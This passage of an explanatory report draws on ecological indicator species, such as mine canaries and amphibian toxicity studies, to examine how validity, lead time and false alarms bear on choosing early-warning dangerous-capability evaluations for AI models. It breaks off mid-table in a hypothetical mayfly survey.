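# Choosing early-warning tests for AI capabilities: what ecology's indicator species show about validity, lead time and false alarms

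## Indicator species and AI capability tests

An indicator species is an organism whose presence, number or condition ecologists use to infer something that is harder to measure directly. Certain lichens, for example, die out where sulphur dioxide pollutes the air, so their absence suggests the gas is present. An indicator's target is what it should reveal, in this case the pollution. A sentinel is an indicator that people choose because it should respond before harm reaches the people or system they want to protect.

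AI developers also want to know when a model is getting close to a dangerous ability while there is still time to prepare, and they have begun to write tests for this. Ecologists have used warning indicators for much longer. They have checked some of their indicators against what later happened, and many of those failed. The criteria ecologists use to judge indicators might therefore help developers choose warning tests for AI.

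### Indicators, measurements and the mine canary

Landres, Verner and Thomas (1988), in *Ecological Uses of Vertebrate Indicator Species*, distinguish indicators from measures. A measure quantifies the factor of interest itself. An indicator stands in for a factor that is too difficult, inconvenient or expensive to measure, and it need not have any simple causal relationship with that factor. Heink and Kowarik, in *What are indicators?* (2010), doubt that the distinction is so clear, since many accepted measurements are also indirect. Scientists calculate density from other quantities, for example, and still call the result a measurement. This objection seems right. Indicators and measures probably differ in degree, according to how long and how uncertain the chain of reasoning is from what the observer sees to what the observer wants to know.

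Sources also use the word "sentinel" differently. NASA gives it as a synonym for indicator species, but it is useful to distinguish the two terms because an indicator may not provide early warning. The absence of lichens that vanished years ago can still show that the air is dirty, even if their loss gave no timely warning.

The canary in the coal mine is the classic sentinel. Its target was carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no colour, taste or smell that is produced by mine fires and explosions. Miners had previously relied on whether a candle or lamp would stay lit, but *Canaries, germs, and poison gas*, an article on the physiologist J. S. Haldane, notes that carbon monoxide has no effect on the flame. Validity is the degree to which a change in an indicator supports the conclusion that people draw about the target, so the lamp had no validity as an indicator of carbon monoxide.

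Haldane used small animals to test for gas. In the Snaefell mining disaster, a party of thirty men were climbing down the ladders when they found it hard to breathe. They tried to escape, but hurrying made them weaker and more breathless, and nineteen of them died from the gas. The people who explored the mine afterwards used Haldane's mouse test. According to *Progress in State Medicine*, a report from the period, a mouse reacts much more quickly than a man, and a rat takes twice as long to react as a mouse.

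The US Bureau of Mines ran experiments to decide which species to use. The Colliery Guardian (1913) reported that pigeons showed only slight distress after 11 minutes in air with 0.25% carbon monoxide. A Bureau circular of 1916, which the University of Pittsburgh reproduces, recommended canaries over mice, sparrows and pigeons. Canaries could also be reused, because a collapsed bird always recovered if someone moved it quickly to good air.

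*The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide* (Yant, Patty and colleagues, 1930) explains why a canary reacts to the gas sooner than a man. The bird breathes far more air in proportion to its volume of blood, so it absorbs the gas faster and reaches serious poisoning in less time. A man is also poor at detecting his own danger. The Colliery Guardian described one who left a test atmosphere after 20 minutes with little discomfort and became very sick an hour later.

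By 1921 there was something closer to a direct measurement. *Tests of Carbon Monoxide Detector In Mines* (Harrington and Dyer, 1921) describes a small glass tube of chemicals that turned green when carbon monoxide passed through it, with a colour scale for reading off the percentage. The user still inferred the concentration from a colour, but the inference was short and gave a number for the gas itself instead of the state of a bird.

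In the 1921 figures that Harrington and Dyer quote, canaries quickly show distress at 0.15% carbon monoxide and mice at about 0.20%, but men doing hard work are quickly and seriously affected at anything above 0.10%. The National Research Council's *Animals as Sentinels* (1991) bases an animal's value as an early warning on whether it responds faster than a human with the same exposure and whether it responds at a lower dose. The canary clearly responds faster, but its advantage in dose is doubtful on these figures, because a labouring miner could be in trouble between 0.10% and 0.15% while the bird showed little distress.

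Estimates of how much warning the bird gives also differ. The article on Haldane gives a figure of about 20 minutes. Yant and colleagues call the margin "not very wide" because the man keeps absorbing gas while the bird sickens. They also warn that an occasional bird tolerates the gas too well to show any sign before the man is in difficulty.

### Why amphibians became the standard case

Around 1990, ecologists began to treat frogs, toads and salamanders as early warnings of environmental damage. At the First World Congress of Herpetology, in Canterbury in 1989, biologists compared accounts of vanishing populations and began to wonder whether they were seeing a general trend. That December, the Los Angeles Times' *Frogs' Decline Stirs Concerns* reported local declines of 50% to 90% and said scientists feared that the losses signalled widespread environmental damage of some unknown kind. The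 US National Research Council held a workshop on the subject in Irvine, California, in February 1990. Later research supports the alarm about amphibians themselves. *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines* (Crawford‐Ash, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that 41% of amphibian species are under threat.

Whether amphibians warn of danger to anything else is a separate question. Blaustein (1994), in *Chicken Little or Nero's Fiddle?*, sets out the argument that they do, which starts from their bodies. Amphibians have permeable skin without scales, hair or feathers, and their eggs have no hard or leathery shell. Many species live first in water and then on land, so contaminants in either habitat can reach them. Quaranta, Bellantuono and colleagues (2009), in *Why Amphibians Are More Sensitive than Mammals to Xenobiotics*, confirmed that the skin is permeable, finding that five substances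 passed through frog skin 26 to 302 times as readily as through pig ear skin.

There was reason to expect frogs to respond early, but nobody had tested whether they respond before the rest of an ecosystem. The Bureau of Mines had done a comparable test for canaries, exposing them and men to the same gas and watching who fell ill first. Blaustein, defending amphibians as indicators against two sceptics, Joseph Pechmann and Henry Wilbur, claimed only that they make excellent canaries in some cases, and added that real canaries are probably better in coal mines.

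### Dangerous-capability evaluations and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. Evaluators set the model tasks, often with software tools, and score the results. The scores feed into frontier safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-evaluation organisation METR, describes these as protocols that leading AI companies use to try to keep the risks of their most advanced models at an acceptable level. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 companies that followed, and traces laws in California, New York and the European Union to the same idea.

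Most of these policies have relied on thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer commits to act, for instance by guarding the model against theft or restricting what it will help users with. Google DeepMind (2024) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, the company considers how a model could cause severe harm in a given field, then asks what minimum ability the model would need to contribute to that harm.

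If the only test is the dangerous task itself, the capability already exists by the time a model passes. The model's weights are on company servers, perhaps behind security that the company designed for something less dangerous, and staff may already be using the model. Better safeguards take time to build. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* states that if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests.

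A run of failures also doesn't show how far a model is from success, which may be years or one training run away. Some policies have required an estimate of that distance. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports.) To judge how far away a model is, an evaluator needs tasks that models begin to pass while their capabilities are still well below the threshold.

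The idea of an early-warning test is well established among AI developers. Google DeepMind planned from the start to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level, and its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* gave these tests their own "alert threshold". In April 2026 the company added a further tier, tracked capability levels, to spot less extreme risks sooner, as it explains in an update to Google DeepMind (2025). It is harder to show that a given test does warn early, which its name alone cannot establish.

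### What links an indicator to its target

Landres and colleagues show the logic of indicator species in a simple diagram. Solid lines, which represent cause and effect, run from outside factors such as history, climate, plants, animals and human activity to both the indicator species and the species of interest. A dashed line between the two species represents inference, because one need not affect the other.

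A forester might count a common bird to learn about a rarer one, because logging, hard winters and predators affect both. When the common bird declines, the forester concludes that the rare one is probably declining too. This conclusion is sound only if the causes of the decline affect both birds in the same way. A disease that kills only the common bird would produce the same count but make the conclusion false.

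The canary is an easy case by this standard. The same gas affects both bird and miner, and experiments had shown what it does to each. Landres and colleagues accept that indicators of contaminants generally require little inference. They criticize longer inferences, from the numbers of one species to the numbers of another or to the quality of a whole habitat.

The diagram's source covers only wildlife, so applying it to AI is this report's inference. In the AI version, a probe replaces the indicator species, and the target capability replaces the species of interest. A probe is an evaluation task that evaluators choose because success on it should precede the target capability. The outside factors are training (what the developer trains the model on and by what method) and scale (the size of the model and the amount of data and computing power that go into it). These factors affect both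 the probe score and the target capability. Passing the probe does not give the model the dangerous ability, just as the common bird's decline does not kill the rare one.

If that picture is right, a probe can mislead in two ways. A developer might train a model on exercises that happen to resemble the probe, which would raise the score without improving the target capability. Or a new training method might improve the target capability in a way the probe doesn't detect, so the score would stay flat as the danger grew. The second failure is more worrying. It also seems closer to the forester's problem than to the miner's, because there are many causes and nobody has measured how each one affects both the probe score and the target capability.

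### Three candidates for the sentinel

An easier task, a component skill, or a smaller or earlier model could serve as a sentinel for an AI capability. These three categories are inferred from the ecological cases, not taken from any developer's policy. One example of a target capability is breaking into a defended company network without human help.

An easier task is a simpler version of the target task, such as breaking into a small network with known flaws and no defenders. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, comes close to this. It starts with preliminary tests that need few resources and sets "pre-hazard thresholds" below the hazardous ones. An easier task is useful because it resembles the target, but nobody knows in advance how long a model will take to progress from the easy version to the hard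 one. It might do so in a single round of training.

A component skill is one part of the full attack, such as finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. If no model could carry out the attack without this skill, the skill is a precursor to the target capability. A test for a precursor has a considerably stronger link to the target, because the target depends directly on the skill being tested. But many models may have the skill and lack everything else the attack requires, so the test would raise early and frequent false alarms. It may also give little warning, because the last missing skill and the full capability could appear together.

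Evaluators can also give the same task to a smaller or earlier model. A small model lacks the sensitivity that made the canary useful, although this kind of test most resembles the canary in using a separate subject under the same conditions. The canary succumbed more readily than the miner, whereas a small model will usually acquire a difficult ability later than a large one, if at all. Its failure on the target task is therefore poor evidence that a larger model would fail. A series of smaller models can show a trend if their scores rise steadily enough with size for evaluators to extend the curve. An earlier model is available before its successor, so even its partial successes give some notice of what the successor may do.

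### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Judging any sentinel requires counting its alarms and the events it is meant to warn of. In a hypothetical example, evaluators follow 200 training runs, give the same probe in each, and count any score above a fixed level as an alarm.

| | Target capability appears | Target capability never appears |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 8 | 19 |
| **No alarm** | 2 | 171 |

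The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs. The capability appeared in 10 of 200 runs, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of events that an alarm preceded, which was 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an event in which the alarm went off, which was 19 of 190, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that an event followed, which was 8 of 27, or about 30%. A probe can therefore have a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate even though most of its alarms are false.

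In disease surveillance, two of these have other names: "sensitivity" is the ability to capture the intended cases, and "predictive value positive" is the share of reported cases that prove genuine (Michigan State University, 2023). In ecology, sensitivity more often means how small an exposure makes an organism respond. For AI tests, the word is best kept for the equivalent, which is how small a gain in capability moves the score.

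The right-hand column holds the negative cases, the runs in which the dangerous capability never appeared. These are easy to neglect, but someone who studied only the ten runs in which it did appear could calculate the detection rate and not how often the probe gives a false alarm.

The table doesn't show lead time, which is the interval from the alarm to the event. The eight correct alarms might have come a year ahead or a few hours ahead. A developer needs usable lead time, which is the lead time minus the delay in noticing the alarm and the time needed to respond. If an alarm comes four months before the capability, the evaluators take a month to notice it, and better security takes two months to install, one month remains. If the security work takes six months instead, the safeguards arrive three months after the capability, even though the alarm was correct.

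## Sensitivity: do amphibians respond first?

Whether pollution harms frogs before other animals depends on how sensitive frogs are to it, which toxicologists have measured in many thousands of laboratory tests. For most pollutants, amphibians have average or below-average sensitivity compared with other animals.

### How much poison it takes

To measure sensitivity, a laboratory puts groups of animals into water with different concentrations of a chemical and counts the deaths. The OECD's standard fish test calls for at least five concentrations, preferably each no more than 2.2 times the one below. It requires at least seven fish at each concentration and at least seven in a control group in clean water. The laboratory counts the dead after 24, 48, 72 and 96 hours and estimates the LC50, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2020) defines as the concentration expected to kill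 half the test subjects. A low LC50 means the animal is sensitive to that chemical.

Hammond, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Phylogeny meets ecotoxicology*, ran such tests on tadpoles with the insecticide endosulfan. They kept the tadpoles in groups of ten in half a litre of water for four days, at six nominal concentrations from 1 to 500 parts per billion (ppb), and replaced the water and insecticide daily. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the deaths to estimate the LC50, the concentration that kills half the tadpoles. Adding seven species from earlier work gave them LC50s for 15 species of frog and toad. The bullfrog was the most sensitive, with an LC50 of 1.3 ppb, and the spring peeper, a small chorus frog, was the least sensitive, at 112 ppb, about 86 times as high.

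### Locating the most sensitive 5% of species

With a spread that wide, a regulator can't tell from a single LC50 what concentration would protect a whole pond. Regulators can instead use a species sensitivity distribution, which is a statistical curve fitted to species ranked by LC50 or another measure of harm. The curve shows the share of species that a given concentration would affect. The Government of Canada's *Species sensitivity distributions for water quality guidelines and ecological risk assessment* describes the usual rules. Each species contributes one value, and most cases need at least seven species, typically three fish, three invertebrates and one plant or alga. Regulators generally set their limit from the 5th percentile of the curve, which toxicologists call the HC5 because that concentration is hazardous to 5% of species.

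The 15 tadpole species can serve as a worked example. Their LC50s, in ppb, are 1.3, 2.8, 3.3, 3.7, 9.0, 13.0, 15.0, 21.3, 25.5, 31.4, 51.0, 55.5, 56.4, 67.7 and 112. The values bunch together at the low end, so it is usual to work with their logarithms, which follow a bell curve more closely. The base-10 logarithms have a mean of 1.214 and a standard deviation of 0.586. In a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so:

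log HC5 = 1.214 − (1.645 × 0.586) = 0.250

HC5 = 10^0.250 ≈ 1.8 ppb

The curve predicts that 1.8 ppb would kill at least half the tadpoles in one species in twenty. The bullfrog's LC50 is already below that level. The Canadian rules call for a review when a tested species falls below the 5th percentile, especially when the data are deaths. All 15 species are frogs and toads, so a real guideline would also need data on fish, invertebrates and plants, which would probably lower the figure. Although endosulfan is one of the most toxic pesticides known for amphibians, Hammond and colleagues quote LC50s of only 0.1 to 1.7 ppb for three kinds of fish.

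### Kerby's comparison of amphibians with other animals

Jacob Kerby of the University of South Dakota and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in *An examination of amphibian sensitivity to environmental contaminants* (2010), using AQUIRE, the EPA's database of toxicity tests on aquatic species.

Accounts of the study's size differ. Kaplan's *Amphibians rarely give earliest warning of pollution* reports that the team began with more than 28,000 tests and found 23,942 suitable for the comparison, covering 73 chemicals and 1,075 species. A Yale University press release, *Amphibians as environmental omen disputed* (2009), gives 28,000 tests, 107 chemicals and 1,279 species. The larger numbers probably describe the data before the team excluded chemicals with too few amphibian tests. *Scientific Opinion on the state of the science on pesticide risk assessment* (Ockleford, Adriaanse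 and colleagues, 2018), by a European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) panel, gives "almost 24,000" tests, which matches Kaplan's smaller total.

Kerby's team took LC50s from tests lasting 24 to 96 hours and built species sensitivity distributions for amphibians, with 44 species, and for 13 other classes of organism. They then compared the midpoints of the curves, the concentrations at which half the species in a group have reached their LC50. The amphibian midpoint was generally above the average for all groups, so it took more poison than usual to kill them. Combining the accounts by Kaplan and by Ockleford and colleagues gives these results for each type of chemical:

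| Chemicals | Sensitivity of amphibians | Most sensitive group |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy metals | Low to moderate | Branchiopods |
| Other inorganic chemicals | Low to moderate | Branchiopods |
| Pesticides | Low to moderate | Insects, for insecticides |
| Phenols | High | Amphibians |

(Branchiopods are small crustaceans such as water fleas. Kaplan's article has "brachiopods", which are marine shellfish, but this is probably a slip.)

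David Skelly of Yale, a member of the team, said in the press release that, for most classes of chemical, frogs range "from being moderately susceptible to being bullet-proof". The paper suggested that amphibians might be better described as "miners in a coal mine". Sharon Lawler, an ecologist at the University of California, Davis, told Kaplan that amphibians, like miners, are sensitive to contaminants but may not be the first to show symptoms. A pond full of frogs is therefore weak evidence that the water is clean. Kerby pointed out that invertebrates may already have died off unnoticed, since people are more likely to spot the loss of frogs than of mussels.

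This result is limited to chemicals in water and to amphibian eggs and larvae. The argument from permeable skin also applies on land, where a frog may sit on sprayed soil, but Ockleford and colleagues note that no standard test exists for amphibians at the land stage of life. They also cite studies in which approved pesticides, applied at legal rates, killed frogs and toads on land. Amphibians could be more sensitive than other animals there, but Kerby's data can't show whether they are.

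### Why other comparisons favour amphibians

Earlier tests by the toxicologist Birge seem to contradict Kerby. Martini, Tarazona and Pablos (2012), in *Are Fish and Standardized FETAX Assays Protective Enough for Amphibians?*, report that Birge compared the LC50 of an amphibian with that of a fish 573 times. The amphibian was more sensitive in 386 of those comparisons (67%).

The EFSA opinion reports figures of 42% to 59% from an EPA analysis of 43 pesticides, which compared the African clawed frog with fish in tests of at least 21 days. People sometimes cite these figures as EFSA's own result. The analysts used the highest concentration that caused no observed harm, rather than LC50s. The frog had the lower value in 42% of comparisons for death, 53% for body weight and 59% for length. None of these differences was statistically significant, and two equally sensitive animals would produce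 figures close to 50%. The EFSA panel itself concluded that amphibians are more sensitive than fish in about 30% of short-term comparisons and about 50% of long-term ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of species. Martini and colleagues reproduce Birge's LC50s for copper in twelve amphibians and four fish. Five of the amphibians were more sensitive than rainbow trout, but eleven were more sensitive than largemouth bass. Pooling these comparisons would give a percentage that depended mainly on how many of the fish were trout. The choice of amphibian matters as much. Birge rated the African clawed frog, the usual laboratory species, as one of the most tolerant of 25 amphibians, so the EPA's figures may understate how sensitive other frogs are.

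Kerby also asked a broader question than Birge, because groups other than fish might respond before amphibians. Ockleford and colleagues describe a comparison of how sensitive amphibians, fish, invertebrates and water plants are to 24 pesticides. Invertebrates were the most sensitive group for eleven of the pesticides, plants for ten, fish for two and amphibians for one. Amphibians could be more sensitive than most fish and still be much less sensitive than water fleas. Kerby's comparison is therefore more relevant to someone who wants the earliest sign of damage to a pond.

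Even when amphibians are compared only with fish, which group is more sensitive depends on the chemical. In tests of organic compounds by Birge's group, amphibians were more sensitive than rainbow trout in just 35% of cases. *Acute toxicity of metals in Rhinella diptycha and Leptodactylus fuscus at different temperatures* (Freitas and Costa, 2026) combined new tests on two Brazilian species with published LC50s. Tadpoles were more sensitive than fish to cadmium, copper and lead, but some fish were more sensitive to nickel and zinc.

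Results also depend on the endpoint, meaning which effect the laboratory records and when. Endosulfan can kill tadpoles days after they return to clean water, and a 96-hour test misses those deaths. When Hammond and colleagues kept counting deaths for four more days, the spring peeper's LC50 fell from 112 to 26 ppb, and it was no longer the least sensitive species. The animals' age matters too. *Fungicide Exposure Induces Sensitivity Differences in Aquatic Life Stages of European Common Frogs* (Adams and Brühl, 2020) reports an LC50 of 1.01 milligrams per litre for hatchlings and 2.68 for an earlier stage of the same species. Water temperature can also change the result. In one of Freitas and Costa's species, warming the water from 28 to 34 °C cut the LC50 for cadmium from 1.19 to 0.20 milligrams per litre.

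### What amphibians may still be good for

Rick Relyea, a toxicologist then at the University of Pittsburgh and one of Hammond's co-authors, told Kaplan that amphibians are far from useless. Relyea said they seem to be poor indicators of harm to invertebrates but may be much better at predicting the decline of other vertebrates, including humans, though "we don't have an answer yet."

Later evidence from comparisons with fish only partly supports the idea that amphibians respond first. If amphibians are the more sensitive animal in 30% of short-term comparisons, a fish will usually die first in a chemical spill. In long-term exposure, the two are about equally sensitive. The tests on aquatic animals can't show whether frogs respond before people do.

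The evidence is stronger for Relyea's claim that pollution harms amphibians. Egea-Serrano, Relyea and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding of the impact of chemicals on amphibians*, pooled published experiments and found that pollution had a moderate to large negative effect on amphibians overall, at concentrations that occur in the environment. But a pollutant can badly harm an animal without harming it before other species. In the terms used earlier, amphibians may be reasonable indicators of chemical pollution but poor sentinels for most of it, though they look like good sentinels for phenols.

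No other animal seems able to replace amphibians as a general early-warning species. Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* are a standard laboratory species, partly because of their reputation for sensitivity. Kerby and Geerdes (2014), in *The inadequacy of Daphnia in regulatory aquatic toxicity testing*, compared them with other groups across 29 categories of chemical. At least one other group was significantly more sensitive in 19 categories, and *Daphnia* were the least sensitive in four, including the category that contains the common herbicide atrazine.

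Calling a species sensitive therefore makes little sense without naming the hazard. The spring peeper was among the more sensitive amphibians in Birge's copper tests and the least sensitive in the four-day endosulfan tests. Hammond and colleagues point out that nine of their species hardly differ in their response to the weedkiller glyphosate, although their LC50s for endosulfan range from 1.3 to 112 ppb. Knowing which of those nine was most sensitive to endosulfan would be of almost no help in choosing one as a sentinel for glyphosate.

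### Ordering AI tasks by when models first pass them

An AI evaluator can ask how much capability a model needs before it passes a given task. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, answers this by estimating the ability of the examinees and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the probability that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the model succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 2 solves a task of difficulty 2 in 50% of attempts and a task of difficulty 4 in about 12%.

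The difficulty b marks the halfway point of an S-shaped curve, as the LC50 does. This similarity suggests that b is the AI counterpart of the LC50, with capability in place of the poison's concentration. A task with a low b responds early, like a species with a low LC50.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that a task's difficulty should depend on both how many models fail it and how capable those models are. Counting failures alone would be simpler, but it would make a task that only weak models have tried look harder than it is. The study therefore used 12 models of varied ability and gave each up to 32 attempts at a task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) adds a correction for guessing, because even a model with no ability gets a quarter of four-option questions right.

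For a single hazard such as cyberattack, evaluators would give every candidate task to a range of models from weak to strong, estimate each task's b, and rank the tasks by it. Tasks that models pass well before they reach the target capability could serve as probes. A biological hazard would need different tasks and a new scale.

This takes more work than putting everything on one scale, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does for simplicity. There is a case for the single scale. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that abilities on most benchmarks used in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, are strongly aligned, so models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. The alignment is weaker for benchmarks that measure what a model achieves with extra computation when it is used. In *Messier* (2026), rankings of models on scales for general capability,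 programming and mathematics each correlated at about 0.84 with an established index from the research group Epoch AI.

Ecology gives a reason not to rely on such correlations when choosing a sentinel. Even when the overall correlation is high, predictions can be very wrong for the one hazard that matters. Ockleford and colleagues describe a review in which the LC50s of fish and amphibians had a correlation of 0.81 across 55 chemicals. But amphibians were more than ten times as sensitive as fish to six of those chemicals, and more than a hundred times as sensitive to two.

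Results for individual models show the same problem. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ranks the same models differently for different types of task. In its data, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 77% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 35% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. Llama-3.1-8B, which is several times larger, scored 61% and 82%. With a pass mark of 70%, Qwen would pass only mathematics and Llama only trivia. This is plausibly because a larger model can store more facts, while training can make even a small one good at mathematics. These are modest models and harmless subjects, but if dangerous capabilities behave in the same way, the order in which one developer's models pass tasks may not hold for another developer's models.

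Tasks that take people equally long also become feasible for AI models at different times in different fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human professionals need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that this horizon differs between domains by orders of magnitude. A model that can complete an eight-hour programming job may fail at a task in another field that takes a person minutes. The tasks behind METR's main estimate come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They would be a poor guide to the order in which models become able to do biological tasks.

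Comparisons made only at the 50% mark can hide differences at lower rates. In the endosulfan tests, the western toad and the western chorus frog had similar LC50s, 68 and 56 ppb, but a tenth of the toads died at 7 ppb, whereas it took 22 ppb to kill a tenth of the frogs. An evaluator who ordered AI tasks only by the ability at which models reach 50% success would miss a difference like this. Low success rates can matter because an attacker whose model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty tries. Where failed attempts have little downside, it would be better to order tasks by the ability at which models reach 10%.

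A toxicology laboratory can raise the concentration until every animal dies, but an evaluator can't test a model more capable than the best one available. If every model fails the target task every time, the evaluator can rank the tasks that some models already pass and place the target after them, but can't tell how much harder the target is than the last of them.

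## Validity: when a change in the indicator means what it is taken to mean

An indicator can respond early and still mislead, because something other than the expected hazard may have set it off. Suppose frogs vanish from a pond below a farm, and villagers who drink from the same stream conclude that pesticide will soon make them ill. Their argument has three premises:

1. The indicator changed: the pond really has fewer frogs than before.
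2. The hazard caused the change: pesticide killed the frogs, and not a disease or a dry spring.
3. The target responds to the same hazard: the pesticide in the stream can also harm people.

If the villagers are 80% sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, they should be only about 51% sure that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Some inferences from an indicator need fewer steps. An ecologist who infers sulphur dioxide from missing lichens wants to know about the gas itself, so the inference does not depend on another organism responding as the lichens do.

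Definitions of "indicator" differ in how much evidence of validity they require. Heink and Kowarik quote one from 1998 that requires a close correlation between the indicator and the thing it indicates, preferably with a single direct cause. Other definitions require only that an indicator "describe" or "reflect" its subject, so a species can qualify before anyone has investigated why its numbers change.

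Even detecting a change in an indicator species' numbers can be expensive. Landres and colleagues cite an estimate that it would cost more than a million dollars a year to detect, with 95% confidence, a 10% change in the number of pileated woodpeckers from one year to the next.

### What caused the change

The draft plan for one US National Forest proposed the raccoon as an indicator of habitat along rivers and streams. Raccoons live there, but they also thrive on human garbage and can live in many other places. A growing raccoon population might therefore reflect better riverside habitat or poorly managed garbage at a campsite. Landres and colleagues use the case to argue that the link between an indicator and what it indicates should be causal, not merely a correlation. Otherwise a manager can't separate the influence of habitat from that of weather, predators, disease or competing species.

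Elk are a poor indicator for a similar reason. Some National Forests proposed them as a guide to habitat for other animals, but hunters and wildlife managers directly control elk numbers. An increase in a species' numbers can also mislead. Starlings became more common in North America because they drive other birds out of nesting holes, which did not require a change in the environment.

The amphibian declines raised this problem on a global scale. Berger, Speare and colleagues (1998), in *Chytridiomycosis causes amphibian mortality associated with population declines in the rain forests of Australia and Central America*, proposed a chytrid fungus as the immediate cause of declines in Queensland and Panama. They found it in the skin of sick and dead frogs from mass die-offs, and experiments supported the conclusion that the infection was fatal. Before this, pollution was a plausible explanation,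 and the disappearance of frogs from protected mountain forests far from any farm or factory could be taken as a sign that pollution had reached even there. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked chytrid fungi to declines in at least 501 species.

Where the fungus caused the declines, anyone who read them as a sign of pollution was wrong about the cause. The declines were good evidence of a disease in frogs, but not of a danger to people, because the fungus attacks amphibian skin and doesn't infect humans. The main reason for expecting frogs to reveal pollution was their skin, which also made them vulnerable to a disease unrelated to pollution.

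Deformed frogs were harder to interpret. In 1995, schoolchildren in Minnesota found a pond where many of the leopard frogs had missing or misshapen legs, and pesticides were an obvious possible cause. Johnson, Lunde and colleagues (1999) tested another explanation in *The effect of trematode infection on amphibian limb development and survivorship*. In the laboratory, they exposed tadpoles to *Ribeiroia*, a parasitic flatworm whose larvae leave water snails and burrow into tadpoles. The tadpoles developed deformities that closely matched those in wild frogs, and more parasites caused more deformities and deaths.

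Pesticides could still increase the number of deformed frogs, although they could not cause the deformities without the parasite. Kiesecker (2002), in *Synergism between trematode infection and pesticide exposure*, kept tadpoles in cages in several ponds, some behind mesh fine enough to keep the parasite out. Only tadpoles that the parasite could reach became deformed, but deformities were more common in ponds that received farm runoff. In the laboratory, pesticides made tadpoles less able to resist infection.

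A survey comparing farmland ponds with other ponds would have found more deformities near farms and suggested that pesticides were the cause. Kiesecker could separate the two causes because the cages let one vary without the other. An indicator that can respond to several causes needs this kind of experiment before anyone can interpret its response.

### Whether the target responds in the same way

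Even when ecologists know why one species declined, they may be wrong to expect another to decline too. The expectation is most reasonable within a guild, a group of species that use the same kind of resource, such as birds that take insects from bark. According to a 1981 proposal, ecologists who know how a disturbance affects one member of a guild also know how it affects all the others.

Landres and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that one species in a guild can show how the others are doing. Members of a guild may eat similar food but breed in different places. Habitat may limit the numbers of one species, while predators or conditions on a distant wintering ground limit another. Two species with very similar needs may also compete, so that one does well where the other is absent. In that case, a decline in the indicator species could benefit the target species.

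They also cite a study that compared the densities of 19 bird species, from five guilds, in managed and undisturbed old-growth conifer forest in north-eastern Oregon. In four of the guilds, some species were more common in managed forest and others were less common. In the fifth, the species responded in the same direction, but there were only two of them. This is weak support for the idea that species in a guild respond alike, since two species would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

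The Oregon study compared different forests instead of following the same one over time, so it doesn't directly show that populations diverge from year to year. But a study of yearly changes among birds in Arizona's ponderosa pine forests reached similar conclusions. One 1981 paper suggested that foresters could manage habitat for 414 vertebrate species by looking after elk and three kinds of hawk, which looks very ambitious given this evidence.

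The guild results shouldn't count equally against every inference from one species to another. Logging changes food, shelter, nest sites and predators at once, and each bird species responds to a different mixture of these changes. Species have fewer ways to differ in their response to a single poison, which may be why the lethal concentrations for fish and amphibians are fairly well correlated, with a few large exceptions.

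### How ecologists justify their choices

Despite these criticisms, ecologists usually justify their choice of indicators in published work. Ochs, Lau and colleagues (2016), in *How do ecologists select and use indicator species to monitor ecological change?*, reviewed all 1,914 papers that the journal *Ecological Indicators* published from 2001 to 2014. Of the 817 that used living organisms as indicators, only 17% gave no clear justification for their choice, and 99% used statistical methods to assess how the indicator performed.

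The most common justification, given in 40% of papers, was earlier research. This is reasonable if the earlier result holds in the new place, but Landres and colleagues warn against assuming that it does, because populations of the same species can differ genetically and similar-looking habitats can contain different competitors and predators. Nearly all the papers used statistics, but a statistical test may establish only that a species and a condition occurred together at the sites where the ecologist first noticed the pattern.

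### Measuring association with the indicator value

The best-known measure of such a pattern is the indicator value, or IndVal, which Dufrêne and Legendre (1997) introduced in *Species assemblages and indicator species*. The ecologist first sorts sites into groups, such as clean and polluted ponds, and then calculates two quantities for each species and group:

A (specificity) = the species' mean abundance in the group ÷ the sum of its mean abundances in all groups

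B (fidelity) = the share of sites in the group where the species occurs

IndVal = A × B × 100

(This "specificity" is different from the medical term of the same name, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.)

In a hypothetical survey, an ecologist counts the young of one mayfly species in twelve ponds:

| Ponds | Mayflies in each pond | Mean | Ponds with mayflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14, 12, 9, 7, 6, 0 | 8 | 5 of 6 |
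| Polluted | 8, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 of 6 |

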